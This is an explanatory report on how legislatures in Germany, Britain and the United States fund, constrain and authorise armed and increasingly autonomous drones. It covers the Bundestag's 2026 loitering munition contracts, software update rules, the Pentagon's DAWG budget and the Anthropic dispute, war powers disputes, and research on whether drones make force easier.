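The delay left soldiers without armed drones, which the ministry wanted mainly for their protection. Parliament caused only part of the delay. The American manufacturer General Atomics had also held up the lease with an unsuccessful lawsuit over the lack of competitive bidding.

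*Kamikaze-Drohnen*, a February 2026 commentary in taz, describes resistance to the Heron drone as still fierce in 2020. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the politics. By 2026, according to the commentary, Germans were no longer arguing about whether to buy armed drones, only about the conditions.

A parliament cannot vote separately on a loitering munition and its warhead, as it could with the Heron and its weapons, because the warhead is part of the drone. It could instead buy a drone that attacks only targets an operator has marked, and vote later on whether to allow software that lets the drone search for targets by itself. But a company can enable such software remotely in minutes, so this arrangement needs stronger safeguards than the Heron purchase did.

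### The decision of 25 February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Reuters saw the two submissions for Germany's first loitering munitions. The defence ministry wanted seven-year framework contracts with Helsing and Stark worth more than €4.3 billion in total, starting with orders for about €536 million. Insiders considered the committee's approval certain (Wacket (2026), in *Bundeswehr will Drohnen bei Stark und Helsing bestellen*).

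The committee approved the first orders, worth €268 million for each company, on 25 February, but reduced the framework. According to MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“: Bundeswehr bekommt Kamikazedrohnen*, a binding resolution capped purchases at €1 billion per company, required the ministry to report to parliament and made further purchases depend on a new vote. Together, the two companies can receive up to €2 billion, less than half of what the ministry had proposed.

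Press reports differ on when the ministry needs parliament's approval again. Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) says it needs new approval only for orders above the €1 billion ceiling. MOPO's account, from the news agency dpa, suggests that it needs approval before ordering any further drones. Under the first version, the ministry could order more than €700 million worth of further drones from each company before parliament voted again.

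The ministry did not announce how many drones it was buying. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* puts the order at 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus drones, which fits dpa's report of several thousand from each company. If those figures are right, the average cost is about €62,000 for an HX-2 and €122,000 for a Virtus. The money pays for more than the drones, because neither model was finished.

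Germany's decision to buy drones from Stark and Helsing was unusual because both weapons were still in development. According to taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag*, the companies had only demonstrated them to the Bundeswehr late in 2025, but the ministry considered its need so urgent that these demonstrations had to suffice. It also classed the drones as munitions rather than aircraft, which makes certification easier. Because the Bundeswehr had set its own requirements, Germany would receive different versions from those in Ukraine, so the companies could not cite the Ukrainian drones as proof that the German ones work.

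Members set conditions as safeguards. According to Defense News, the contracts let the government withdraw if a drone fails its qualification tests. The reports are meant to keep members informed while soldiers train with the drones and test them. Doing both at once saves months, but soldiers may already have trained on a drone by the time tests reveal a serious fault.

The committee set the cap because drone technology is changing fast, according to the left-wing newspaper junge Welt. A drone that is up to date now may be obsolete in a few months if the enemy finds a defence against it. Defence minister Boris Pistorius made a similar argument, saying nobody knows whether drones will still dominate the battlefield in five years. taz reports that members also wanted to stop companies from using ambitious promises to profit from the large defence budget.

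Dietmar Bartsch, who handles the subject for the opposition Left party on the committee, objected to any public funding of development, saying that the companies often already had plenty of money from investors. But public funding gives the state some influence over the design, which it would lack if a company developed the drone alone and offered it finished.

The ministry's proposal, when it became public, included no contract for Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company. By the day of the vote, Andreas Schwarz, the Social Democrats' defence budget specialist, expected a third contract on the same terms to reach the committee within weeks. He told Defense News that having three suppliers would let lawmakers and defence officials direct later funding to the best drone. By November, the Bundestag's research service was treating Rheinmetall as one of three suppliers of the Bundeswehr's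 loitering munitions.

In AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026), Schwarz put the cost of the whole programme at about €9 billion. Spending is capped at €1 billion for each of three companies, so the ministry would have to return to parliament for the remaining €6 billion or so. This gives members a strong position for years, provided they know what to ask for at the next vote.

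### Peter Thiel's stake in Stark

Before the vote, the dispute in parliament was mostly about Peter Thiel, who owns part of Stark. Thiel is an American billionaire who is close to President Trump and has criticised liberal democracy, and the Greens wanted to know how much influence he had over the company. Sebastian Schäfer, their defence budget specialist, complained that the government had no findings of its own about who owned a company that was about to receive a contract worth billions.

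Stark replied that Thiel had no influence on its operations and could not block decisions. Pistorius said the stake was below ten percent and gave Thiel no access to or insight into the company's operations. Stark had confirmed this in writing, and the minister had no remaining concerns.

A small shareholder usually has little say in a company, and nobody has presented evidence that Thiel interfered with Stark's drones. The letter did not answer Schäfer's separate complaint, because the government was relying on the word of the company it was about to pay. According to Stark, German rules require a foreign investor to get the economy ministry's approval to hold more than ten percent of an arms company. The same applies to a smaller stake with special rights, such as a say in who sits on the company's boards, so somebody still has to check whether such rights exist.

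The taz commentary points out that the CIA's investment company also owns part of Stark. A link to a foreign intelligence service raises a more direct question about who might see or influence the software than one investor's political opinions do. Either investor could also gain or lose influence during a seven-year contract. Parliament could therefore require the company to report every change in its ownership and its investors' rights, and let the ministry cancel the contract if it objects to a change.

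### Did the committee control the drone's functions?

According to the submissions members received, the weapons circle over an area until an operator on the ground assigns them a target, which they then attack autonomously. The committee therefore approved a weapon for which a person chooses the target.

The known conditions concern money, numbers, tests and reports. Press accounts of the resolution mention no limit on what a drone may do after losing its link, no maximum time between the operator's last decision and the impact, and no ban on a mode that searches for targets. A description in a budget paper is not a contract term, so if Helsing later supplied software that selected targets, members could complain that the ministry had described a different weapon, but they might have no power to stop it.

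Committee members feared paying billions for drones that do not work or soon become useless, and a cap was a reasonable way to limit that loss. It does not protect civilians near the first few thousand drones. About nine months after the first orders, the research service raised its doubts about weapons that lose their link.

Members can still use the cap to control what the drones can do. Before they approve more money, they could demand results from trials with the link switched off, or a contract term that keeps the choice of target with the operator. They would have most influence before the companies deliver the first drones, because the ministry needs their votes to continue the programme. Once the army has 6,500 drones, refusing to buy more would not change them.

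### When an update changes an approved drone

Suppose a committee approves a drone that abandons its attack if the link fails before an operator has marked a target. A year later, the manufacturer offers a €3 million update that lets the drone search for targets within two kilometres instead. The German rule would not require a vote at that price, even though software, rather than a person, would then choose the target if the link failed.

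A threshold in euros made sense when large changes to a weapon, such as a new gun or engine, were usually expensive. With software, the most expensive update may only improve the video, while changing one setting can alter who decides on an attack.

The German defence ministry wants the purchase to include an innovation clause that would keep the drones at the state of the art for years (Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026)). According to junge Welt, the companies are to keep developing the drones together with the soldiers who use them. The military case for this is strong, because drone warfare changes a great deal in seven years. A contract that froze the design of early 2026 would leave the brigade in Lithuania with weapons that Russia had learned to jam.

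Such a clause, however, means that parliament approved a drone whose future abilities nobody could describe at the time of the vote. How much this matters depends on whether the Bundeswehr can refuse an update, whether improvements may cover the choice of targets, and whether anyone has to tell the committee. A clause limited to better batteries and cameras would be harmless, but one that covered every function would let officials and the company agree on more autonomy between themselves.

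Parliament cannot vote on every update, and it would be a mistake to try. Most changes have nothing to do with the decision to use force. The procedure could depend on what an update changes rather than on its price, for example like this:

| Change | Example | Possible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting stays the same | Clearer video, longer battery life | Ministry decides and lists the update in its regular report |
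| Software recognises the same targets better | New training images of tanks with metal cages | Ministry tests first and reports the new error rates |
| Software recognises new types of target | Trucks as well as tanks | New legal review, and notice to the committee before installation |
| Software takes over a decision from a person | Drone searches for a target after losing its link | Committee votes before installation |

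The hardest cases are in the second row. New training images can make the software confuse tractors with tanks more often, and an operator who relies on its suggestions will then approve more wrong targets. The ministry could still treat the new images as routine because they don't change who chooses the target. To tell whether an update had made the drone more dangerous, a parliament would need an error rate in the original contract, measured under conditions that it knows.

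The rule also has to work in wartime. If jamming changes within weeks, soldiers may need a new function before the committee can meet. The law could let the ministry install it at once, but require the ministry to tell the committee within a few days and to remove the function unless members approve it within a month. Ministries tend to make exceptions permanent, so the permission should expire automatically, without a vote.

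Parliamentary control works only if the state controls the software on its drones. A contract can require that drones accept only updates signed by both the manufacturer and the Bundeswehr, and it can give the Bundeswehr the right to return to an earlier version. Access to the source code would help the Bundeswehr check updates before signing them.

American lawmakers are also trying to strengthen their government's rights over the technical data and software it buys. Both chambers' drafts of the 2027 defence policy act would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Such rights generally let the government change software, or have another company work on it, for the government's own purposes. The House version would cover technical data and software under a contract unless the supplier proves otherwise.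 The Senate version would apply only to non-commercial products, which could leave a large gap because much of the AI that armed forces buy started as a commercial product.

### A request for $54.6 billion

In the United States, the sums are far larger and Congress has found it harder to learn what the money would buy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. Its budget was $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme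 or office.

Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The Pentagon put the other $53.6 billion into a planned reconciliation bill, a type of tax and spending bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Ordinary bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes, so the minority party can demand changes. Through reconciliation, the administration could have funded 98 percent of the programme without any Democratic support.

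Jules Hurst, who was running the Pentagon's budget office, gave other reasons for using reconciliation money. He said it leaves the department freer to decide when to commit it and suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said the department would add capabilities step by step rather than "buying one set baseline".

Their argument resembles the German case for an innovation clause and has the same weakness. A legislature can check whether the military bought a specific drone it funded, but if it funds a process for finding good drones, almost any purchase will fit the description. The Pentagon also asked for the money as research funding, which Whitney said it can use to buy drones, though not usually a large number of one model. Members would therefore find it hard to tell from the budget how many armed drones the group was buying.

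When the request came out, the budget document gave no details of how the group would spend the money, according to *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* on the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset. Officials then described the plan to reporters in general terms, and congressional committees may have received more information in confidence. The House Appropriations Committee was still dissatisfied. It wrote in its report that splitting weapons programmes between two kinds of funding keeps Congress from considering a request as a whole and so prevents effective oversight (The Cipher Brief). The committee wants the 2028 budget documents to show each programme's full funding, whatever the source.

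### What Congress granted

Congress had approved none of the requested increase by 5 December 2026.

| Stage | Amount for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Budget for fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Request for 2027, regular budget | $1 billion |
| Request for 2027, reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| House Appropriations Committee's bill | $1 billion |
| Senate appropriators' bill | An additional $3 billion, spread across the armed services |

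The House committee passed its bill 34 to 27, along party lines. Yet the committee's Republican majority called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In the Senate, appropriators moved some of the drone money into the regular budget, which Congress reviews every year.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that Congress quickly passed an earlier package of one-time defence money, but almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee also noted that stopgap funding laws do not renew one-time money, and it added reporting requirements to get budget details sooner.

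The reconciliation bill did not materialise. In October Hegseth was still counting on it to provide roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, but by then the House had offered only $60 billion for all defence needs, mostly for munitions and current wars (MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026)). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, the plan had little chance. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was no longer considering reconciliation for the following year and was looking at "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*).

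The regular defence spending bill had not passed either. The stopgap law expires on 11 December, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that another stopgap would last the whole year. Stopgaps normally keep spending at the previous year's level, which for DAWG was less than half a percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

Congress has therefore kept control of the money, but partly by accident. Members objected to the funding method and then couldn't agree on a budget, but they did not examine a plan for autonomous weapons and reject it. Senator Joni Ernst came closest to that in May, when she warned that the Pentagon's policies were probably lagging behind the group's budget (Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026)).

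The Pentagon may also try to move money within its accounts, which it has long wanted to do without asking Congress each time. Congress allowed a little more flexibility in 2024 but refused broader powers, and its leaders asked for more detail in the department's transfer requests, according to Federal News Network (2026). Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would have its own powers to buy drones. The officials setting it up intend to discuss these powers with Congress by the end of December, Vincent reports.

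Lawmakers can also use the cruder method of withholding officials' travel money to get information. Field notes that several provisions in the Senate's draft of the defence policy act withhold this money until officials meet certain goals. One concerns reports on how the Pentagon buys software. Officials notice the penalty at once, and it does not take equipment from soldiers.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

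The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to accept "any lawful use" of its AI models and kept its terms against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. All the armed services were using its products at the time. At a hearing in May, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the services were supposed to stop using them within two months (The Cipher Brief).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, defended the decision at that hearing. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out uses the department wanted, including battlefield management, directing interceptors and developing weapons. Anthropic had also questioned whether the military had used its software properly in the American raid to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael thought this made the company an unreliable partner. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted all lawful uses, which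 he took as a sign that the Pentagon's terms were reasonable.

Michael's position has democratic support because voters can remove the politicians who decide how the country fights, but not a company's managers. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will be available, which is less certain when the supplier judges each mission afterwards.

One argument for letting suppliers limit how their models are used is that the company that trained a model usually understands its failures better than the buyer does. If the company thinks the model is too unreliable to choose human targets, an army should want to know before buying it. Companies are also generally free to decline a sale. This does not stop the government from carrying out its policy, because it can buy from a competitor, as the Pentagon did.

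When a supplier writes a restriction into a contract, the buyer knows about it from the start, and a legislature can take it into account before approving the money. A supplier that can switch off or slow down a product during an operation has far more power, as Ukraine experienced with the Starshield speed limits. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, but its questions about the raid worried Michael because they suggested that the company might also want a say in particular operations.

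The dispute also shows that a single supplier's refusal does little to limit autonomous weapons, since other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. The White House overruled the Pentagon on only one contract, with the National Security Agency. The new version of that contract restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data but does not limit armed drones.

Slotkin could not understand why the Pentagon had picked a fight with a company that all the services relied on, but she did not want companies to make the rules either. She said Congress was partly responsible for setting "left and right limits". The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* likewise calls on Congress to write limits into the defence policy act, and the Senate committee's draft of the act contains several.

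The arguments about Thiel and Anthropic come from opposite political directions, but both concern a private party's influence over a weapon after the state has paid for it. German critics feared that Thiel, an investor, might have too much influence, and the Pentagon feared the same of Anthropic, a supplier. In both cases, a legislature could require the ministry to disclose, before the vote, every right that a supplier or investor has to inspect, restrict, change or switch off the product.

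### Speed and scrutiny

Supporters of faster purchases have a strong example in Ukraine, where both sides adapt their drones within weeks. A peacetime procedure that takes years could leave soldiers with weapons that no longer work. Germany argued about the Heron TP for years.

In the more recent German and American cases, engineers and officials needed more time than legislators did, so these cases do not show that parliamentary votes are the main cause of delay. The German budget committee had added its conditions and approved the loitering munitions 15 days after the submissions became public. The munitions passed their live-fire trials almost nine months later and had still not completed qualification. The Pentagon had committed only half of its earlier one-time funding nearly a year after Congress provided it.

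Quick approval works best for small orders. An army can buy a few hundred unfinished drones, learn from them and stop if they fail. A long contract for a large number is riskier, because it ties up money the army may need when the technology changes. Senate appropriators warned the Pentagon against multiyear contracts for weapons whose design is not mature. The German cap is based on the same reasoning, although first orders of more than €500 million are large for a trial of unfinished drones.

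A committee can set rules about functions without delaying the first order, by approving a drone whose operator marks its targets and listing the changes that will need another vote. The brigade in Lithuania is not at war, so the Bundestag still has time to agree on that list before a commander there asks for an urgent update.

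## Who authorises the use of armed drones

A parliament's decision to fund an armed drone is separate from the decision to attack with it. Germany, Britain and the United States have different procedures for authorising attacks, all written with soldiers and pilots in mind. These procedures can lead to different outcomes when nobody is aboard the aircraft.

| | Germany | Britain | United States |
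|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government, with the Bundestag's approval | Government, normally after a Commons debate | President, who must stop after 60 days unless Congress approves |
| Basis | Constitutional law | Political convention | War Powers Resolution of 1973 |
| Usual way around a vote | Imminent danger, with a vote afterwards | Emergency, or force too limited to count as conflict | Claim that the operation does not amount to "hostilities" |
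| Effect of having no crew | Probably none | Ministers imply that the convention does not cover drones | Two administrations have cited the low risk to Americans |
| If the government bypasses the legislature | Constitutional court can rule against it | Political damage only | Courts usually dismiss lawsuits |

### Germany's mandates

Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's approval to send armed forces into action abroad. A 2005 law requires the government's request to state the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its approval later.

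The law applies when German soldiers take part in armed operations or are likely to. In 2008 the court ruled that it had applied to German crew on unarmed NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. By the same reasoning, an operator in Germany who fires a missile from a drone in another country would probably need a mandate too, because the test is involvement in fighting rather than personal danger.

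In question 5 of their 2026 inquiry, AfD members asked how the Bundestag could decide in detail on the ethical rules of engagement for AI-supported weapons abroad. Rules of engagement are the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force. The government replied that parliament influences these rules by setting the "framework" in the mandate that every armed deployment needs. This implies that parliament does not decide the rules in detail. The government and the military write them within that framework.

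A mandate could allow loitering munitions in an area for a year without settling whether they may attack after losing the link to their operators. The government could include a limit on such attacks. Members of parliament cannot amend the government's request, so those in the governing coalition would have to demand the limit before the vote, as the Social Democrats did with the weapons for the Heron drone. But mandates are public, and publishing the limit would encourage jamming. The government could give members the exact rule in confidence and publish only the principle.

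In an emergency, such as an attack on the German brigade in Lithuania, the government may act first and seek the Bundestag's approval afterwards. If it refuses, the deployment must end. This could stop later attacks, but the first drones would have reached their targets long before the vote. Any limits on those drones must already be in the brigade's standing rules.

The mandate also does not cover weapons that Germany pays for and another country uses. The Bundestag did not have to authorise any attack by the 4,000 AI-guided drones that Germany funded for Ukraine, because no German soldiers were flying them.

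### Britain's convention

British governments can legally go to war without asking Parliament, using the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers inherited from the monarch. Since 2003, however, a political convention has developed that the House of Commons should have a say first. *The War Powers Convention*, an interview with the political scientist James Strong, traces the convention to votes approving action in Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011, Iraq again in 2014 and Syria in 2015.

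The most important precedent was set on 29 August 2013, when the Commons voted by 285 to 272 against intervening in Syria's civil war and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result. He was the first prime minister to lose a vote on military action since 1782, according to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war*.

British governments have not always held a parliamentary vote on military action. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* cites Mali in 2013, where British forces had no combat role. Theresa May's government struck Syrian chemical weapons facilities in April 2018 without a vote before or after, and justified this on humanitarian grounds.

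Drones may fall outside the convention. The government promises in the Cabinet Manual, its procedural handbook, to hold a debate before committing "troops", except in an emergency. Bennett's *Parliamentary scrutiny of counter-terrorism targeted killings* describes how an MP asked in 2016 whether this covered lethal drone strikes. Defence secretary Michael Fallon answered by repeating the manual's wording, which implied that it did not. A minister later told a Commons committee that the convention does not apply to military action below a certain threshold of conflict, but did not make clear where that threshold lies.

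The word "troops" is a poor test of which operations need authorisation, because Reaper crews are members of the armed forces and their missiles kill people whether or not the crew can be shot at. A threshold based on the amount of force makes more sense, but ministers decide when an operation has crossed it.

### The strike on Reyaad Khan

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force Reaper drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined Islamic State, while he was travelling in a vehicle near Raqqa in Syria. The strike killed two other members of the group, including another Briton, Ruhul Amin. Prime Minister David Cameron said there were no civilian casualties (Airwars' *UK MoD for August 21, 2015*).

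RUSI's *RAF air strike on British citizen* points out that Britain had joined the campaign against Islamic State in 2014 on condition that it operated only in Iraq. The Commons did not approve air strikes in Syria until December 2015. Cameron told MPs about Khan's death on 7 September, 17 days later. In his statement, published by the New Statesman (2015), he said that Khan had been recruiting for Islamic State and planning attacks in Britain, and called the strike an act of self-defence. He argued that there was no alternative because Britain had no troops nearby to arrest Khan and no Syrian government it could work with.

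Witnesses disagreed about Parliament's role at a hearing published in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *The UK Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2015). David Omand argued that Cameron had not gone against the will of the Commons, because the 2013 vote concerned President Assad's forces and Khan belonged to a different enemy. He considered the strike lawful as part of the defence of Iraq, which Britain was already helping to fight Islamic State. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer at the human rights group Reprieve, replied that Cameron had repeatedly promised not to take military action in Syria without Parliament's approval.

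Omand and Gibson can both be right, because a strike can be lawful under the UN Charter and still break a promise to MPs. Omand was mainly addressing whether international law allowed the strike, while Gibson was addressing what the prime minister owed to Parliament.

Cameron could rely on the emergency exception he had described to the Commons in 2014, under which the government might act first and explain afterwards if a critical national interest was at stake. But he said that the strike followed "meticulous planning", which suggests that there had been time to consult somebody. A public debate about Khan would have warned him, so MPs could hardly have voted on the strike itself. They could, however, have voted earlier on whether Britain would use drones against suspects outside the area they had approved, and what evidence that would require.

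The philosopher Thomas Simpson told the committee that he saw no significant moral difference between drones and other air strikes, and the case for self-defence did not depend on the type of aircraft. But a piloted jet would have carried more political risk, and it is unclear whether Cameron would have sent one. Islamic State had captured a Jordanian pilot whose jet crashed near Raqqa in December 2014 and had burned him alive. If it had captured a British pilot, Cameron would have had to explain to the country why the aircraft was in Syria at all.

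The parliamentary inquiries into Khan's death examined the decision only after it had been made. In 2019, a Commons committee proposed a more workable rule for such decisions, under which the House would debate the principles for using drones and special forces even if it could not debate each operation. The committee also wanted ministers to make a statement as soon as possible after using an exception and to seek retrospective approval where necessary. According to Army Technology, the government replied that the existing balance was correct. In its 2023 counter-terrorism strategy, the government still promised only to report to Parliament after a lethal strike of this kind.

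Bennett doubts that a debate on abstract principles would achieve much and would prefer a parliamentary committee with a permanent remit for drones. In the UK Parliament's 2024–26 session, a private member's bill, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, would have required parliamentary approval for deploying armed forces "and military equipment" in armed conflict. This wording would have covered drones deployed without troops, although the bill also provided for exemptions and retrospective approval.

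### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto during the Vietnam War era. A president who sends forces into "hostilities" without congressional approval must report this within 48 hours and then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* treats the 60-day deadline as a limit on presidents, not permission for 60 days of war. The law does not define "hostilities", so a president can avoid the deadline by arguing that an operation does not involve them.

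Barack Obama's administration did this over Libya in 2011. American forces began bombing on 19 March and then moved into a supporting role under NATO, but their aircraft, including armed Predators, continued to strike targets after the 60 days ended. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities because its mission and means were limited, American forces faced limited danger, and the risk of escalation was low. There were no American ground troops and no sustained exchanges of fire.

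Obama's lawyers were divided over this theory. The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed with it, according to a New York Times report that adamfoxie (2025) reposted in *Trump Strikes Killing Inhabitants of Small Boats on Open Sea*. The House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but on the same day it rejected a bill that would have restricted the operation's funding, so Obama could continue without having won a vote.

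Drones were only part of Koh's case, which relied on four limits taken together, and American crews still flew some of the missions. But low risk to Americans had become a reason why Congress did not need to approve the killing of other people.

### The boat strikes

Donald Trump's administration used a narrower version of the argument to justify its attacks on boats that it says carry drugs. Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), a federal court ruling about the secrecy of the legal advice, gives the sequence of events. Trump authorised military force against designated criminal groups on 25 July 2025. On 5 August, defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order that reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone on board before attacking. The strikes began in the Caribbean on 2 September and later spread to the eastern Pacific. The Office of Legal Counsel did not complete its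 memo on their legality until 5 September.

Shortly before the 60-day limit expired in early November, the office's head, T. Elliot Gaiser, told a small group of lawmakers that it did not apply. A senior official told the Washington Examiner (*Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*) that the law concerns putting American service members in harm's way. Most of the attacks came from drones launched from naval ships, too far away for the people on the boats to endanger any Americans. The official concluded that the strikes "do not rise to the level of 'hostilities'".

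On this reading, whether the president needs authorisation from Congress depends on the distance between the attacker and the target. The president could bomb people who cannot shoot back, with no time limit. Drones with a longer range would put more operations outside the law because they keep Americans safer.

Heather Brandon-Smith replies to this argument in a 2026 article for FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. According to a House committee report from the time, the law's drafters chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader and could cover even a confrontation in which nobody had fired. The Trump administration says the boat strikes are part of an armed conflict but are not hostilities, which treats "hostilities" as the narrower term.

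Brandon-Smith's other evidence is weaker. She cites a 2019 resolution in which Congress treated refuelling Saudi-led aircraft over Yemen as hostilities, and a 2020 resolution that did the same for the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Trump vetoed both, so neither became law. She also lists presidents' 48-hour reports on strikes that put few Americans at risk, such as those against Sudan in 1998 and Syria in 2017. But presidents must also report some deployments that involve no hostilities, so filing a report is not a clear admission of hostilities. Even without this evidence, the committee report makes the administration's reading doubtful.

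Congress has not enforced a different reading. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a measure to stop the boat strikes. By 1 December 2026 the strikes had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to a CNN count (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). Six of those people died in a strike on 30 November (Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

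The public still cannot read the legal memo. Members of Congress have had access to it, and some have criticised its reasoning. In a lawsuit by civil liberties groups, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). He thought a third ground, the confidentiality of advice to the president, might protect the whole memo, but only if officials had not circulated it too widely. He ordered the government to show him who had received it. On 27 October he refused the government's request to withdraw that order, calling its arguments "baseless".

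Even if the government loses, the court will have decided only whether the public may read the memo, not whether the strikes are hostilities.

### What happens when nobody denies the fighting

The war with Iran shows how weak the War Powers Resolution can be even when many American lives are at risk. Trump began sustained strikes on 28 February 2026 without congressional approval. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, sees this as part of a new norm in which a president can invade a sovereign country without asking Congress. According to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*, the administration has at times told Congress that hostilities had paused and then restarted. Brandon-Smith calls this kind of argument "salami slicing", because each slice of the conflict gets a new 60-day clock.

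Both chambers of Congress had passed a resolution against the war in Iran by 23 June, and Trump ignored it (Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*). It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 War Powers Resolution requires the president to withdraw forces if Congress passes one, but administrations of both parties have called that requirement unconstitutional. Congress can avoid this problem by passing a bill that goes to the president, but he can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

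On 19 November the Senate rejected another Iran war powers resolution by 51 votes to 48. Republican senator Thom Tillis, who had supported an earlier one, called this one "just a statement from Congress", according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Democrats, who take over the Senate in January, are considering using their control of funding instead.

Courts offer little help, as judges have often dismissed such lawsuits, including those over Kosovo and Libya, because the plaintiffs could not show a concrete injury or because the dispute was considered political. In the current case against the Iran war, the plaintiffs are an American advocacy group and eight Iranian civilians who lost relatives. In December they were still waiting for a ruling (Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court*).

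If Congress included drone strikes in the legal definition of hostilities, presidents would have one less excuse for ordering them without its approval, but members would still need the votes and the will to enforce the limit.

### The argument that drones make force too easy

The boat strikes seem to confirm an old worry that drones make democracies more willing to use force. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who can decide on war will hesitate, because they have to fight it and pay for it. Their reluctance restrains the government. Drones keep the country's own soldiers out of danger, and a single strike costs voters little. If fear of casualties and expense was what held the government back, it will use force more often.

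Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig developed this argument in *Killer Drones* (2012). They observed that democracies like drones because they spare soldiers' lives and promise to spare civilians through precision. The same concerns are supposed to make democracies peaceful, but weapons that satisfy them so well could make democracies more willing to fight. In *Drone Warfare* (2014), John Kaag and Sarah Kreps describe the problem as a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking greater risks when others, in this case the people near the target, bear the consequences.

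There is good evidence that casualties reduce public support for war. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties increased tenfold. Later researchers have objected that people tolerate losses better when they expect to win. Casualties are therefore one of several restraints on a government's use of force, and avoiding them does not give a government unlimited support.

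The Iran war and the boat strikes offer a rough comparison. At least 23 American troops have died in the Iran war, and fuel prices have risen sharply. Democrats forced more than a dozen Senate votes on it, and voters punished Trump's party in November. The boat campaign has lasted 15 months and done the president far less political damage. This fits the theory, although the Iran war is much larger and would have attracted more attention anyway.

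The same comparison also limits the theory. Trump started the Iran war even though American deaths were likely, and voters could respond only at the next election, eight months later. If voters' fear of casualties does not stop a president from starting a conventional war, drones cannot be the main reason democratic restraint fails.

### What survey experiments can measure

James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested part of the argument in experiments with American participants, which they reported in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). Participants read about a possible military operation and said whether they supported it. The researchers randomly varied the operation's purpose and the means of attack, so differences in support between versions should come from those changes.

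People were more willing to support force when it involved drones than when it involved ground troops, which supports the moral hazard argument. The purpose of the operation also affected support. The difference in support between drones and piloted aircraft was much less clear, which suggests that much of the change came earlier, when countries began to fight from the air against enemies who could hardly shoot back. In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, mostly from piloted aircraft, without losing anyone in combat.

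Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in a 2016 experiment that Americans became less supportive of drone strikes when they read criticism that the strikes broke international law. Public support therefore depends partly on what people hear about a strike. The dispute over the boat-strike memo matters politically as well as legally, because voters cannot weigh a legal justification that the government keeps secret.

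None of these experiments measures whether a country goes to war. Participants who approve of an imaginary strike risk nothing, and they have usually read more about its purpose than voters know about a real strike. Leaders may also use drones without public support, especially in secret. To show that drones cause more wars, researchers would have to compare the actions of similar governments with and without drones. This comparison is difficult because governments that buy drones often already expect to fight and buy them for that reason.

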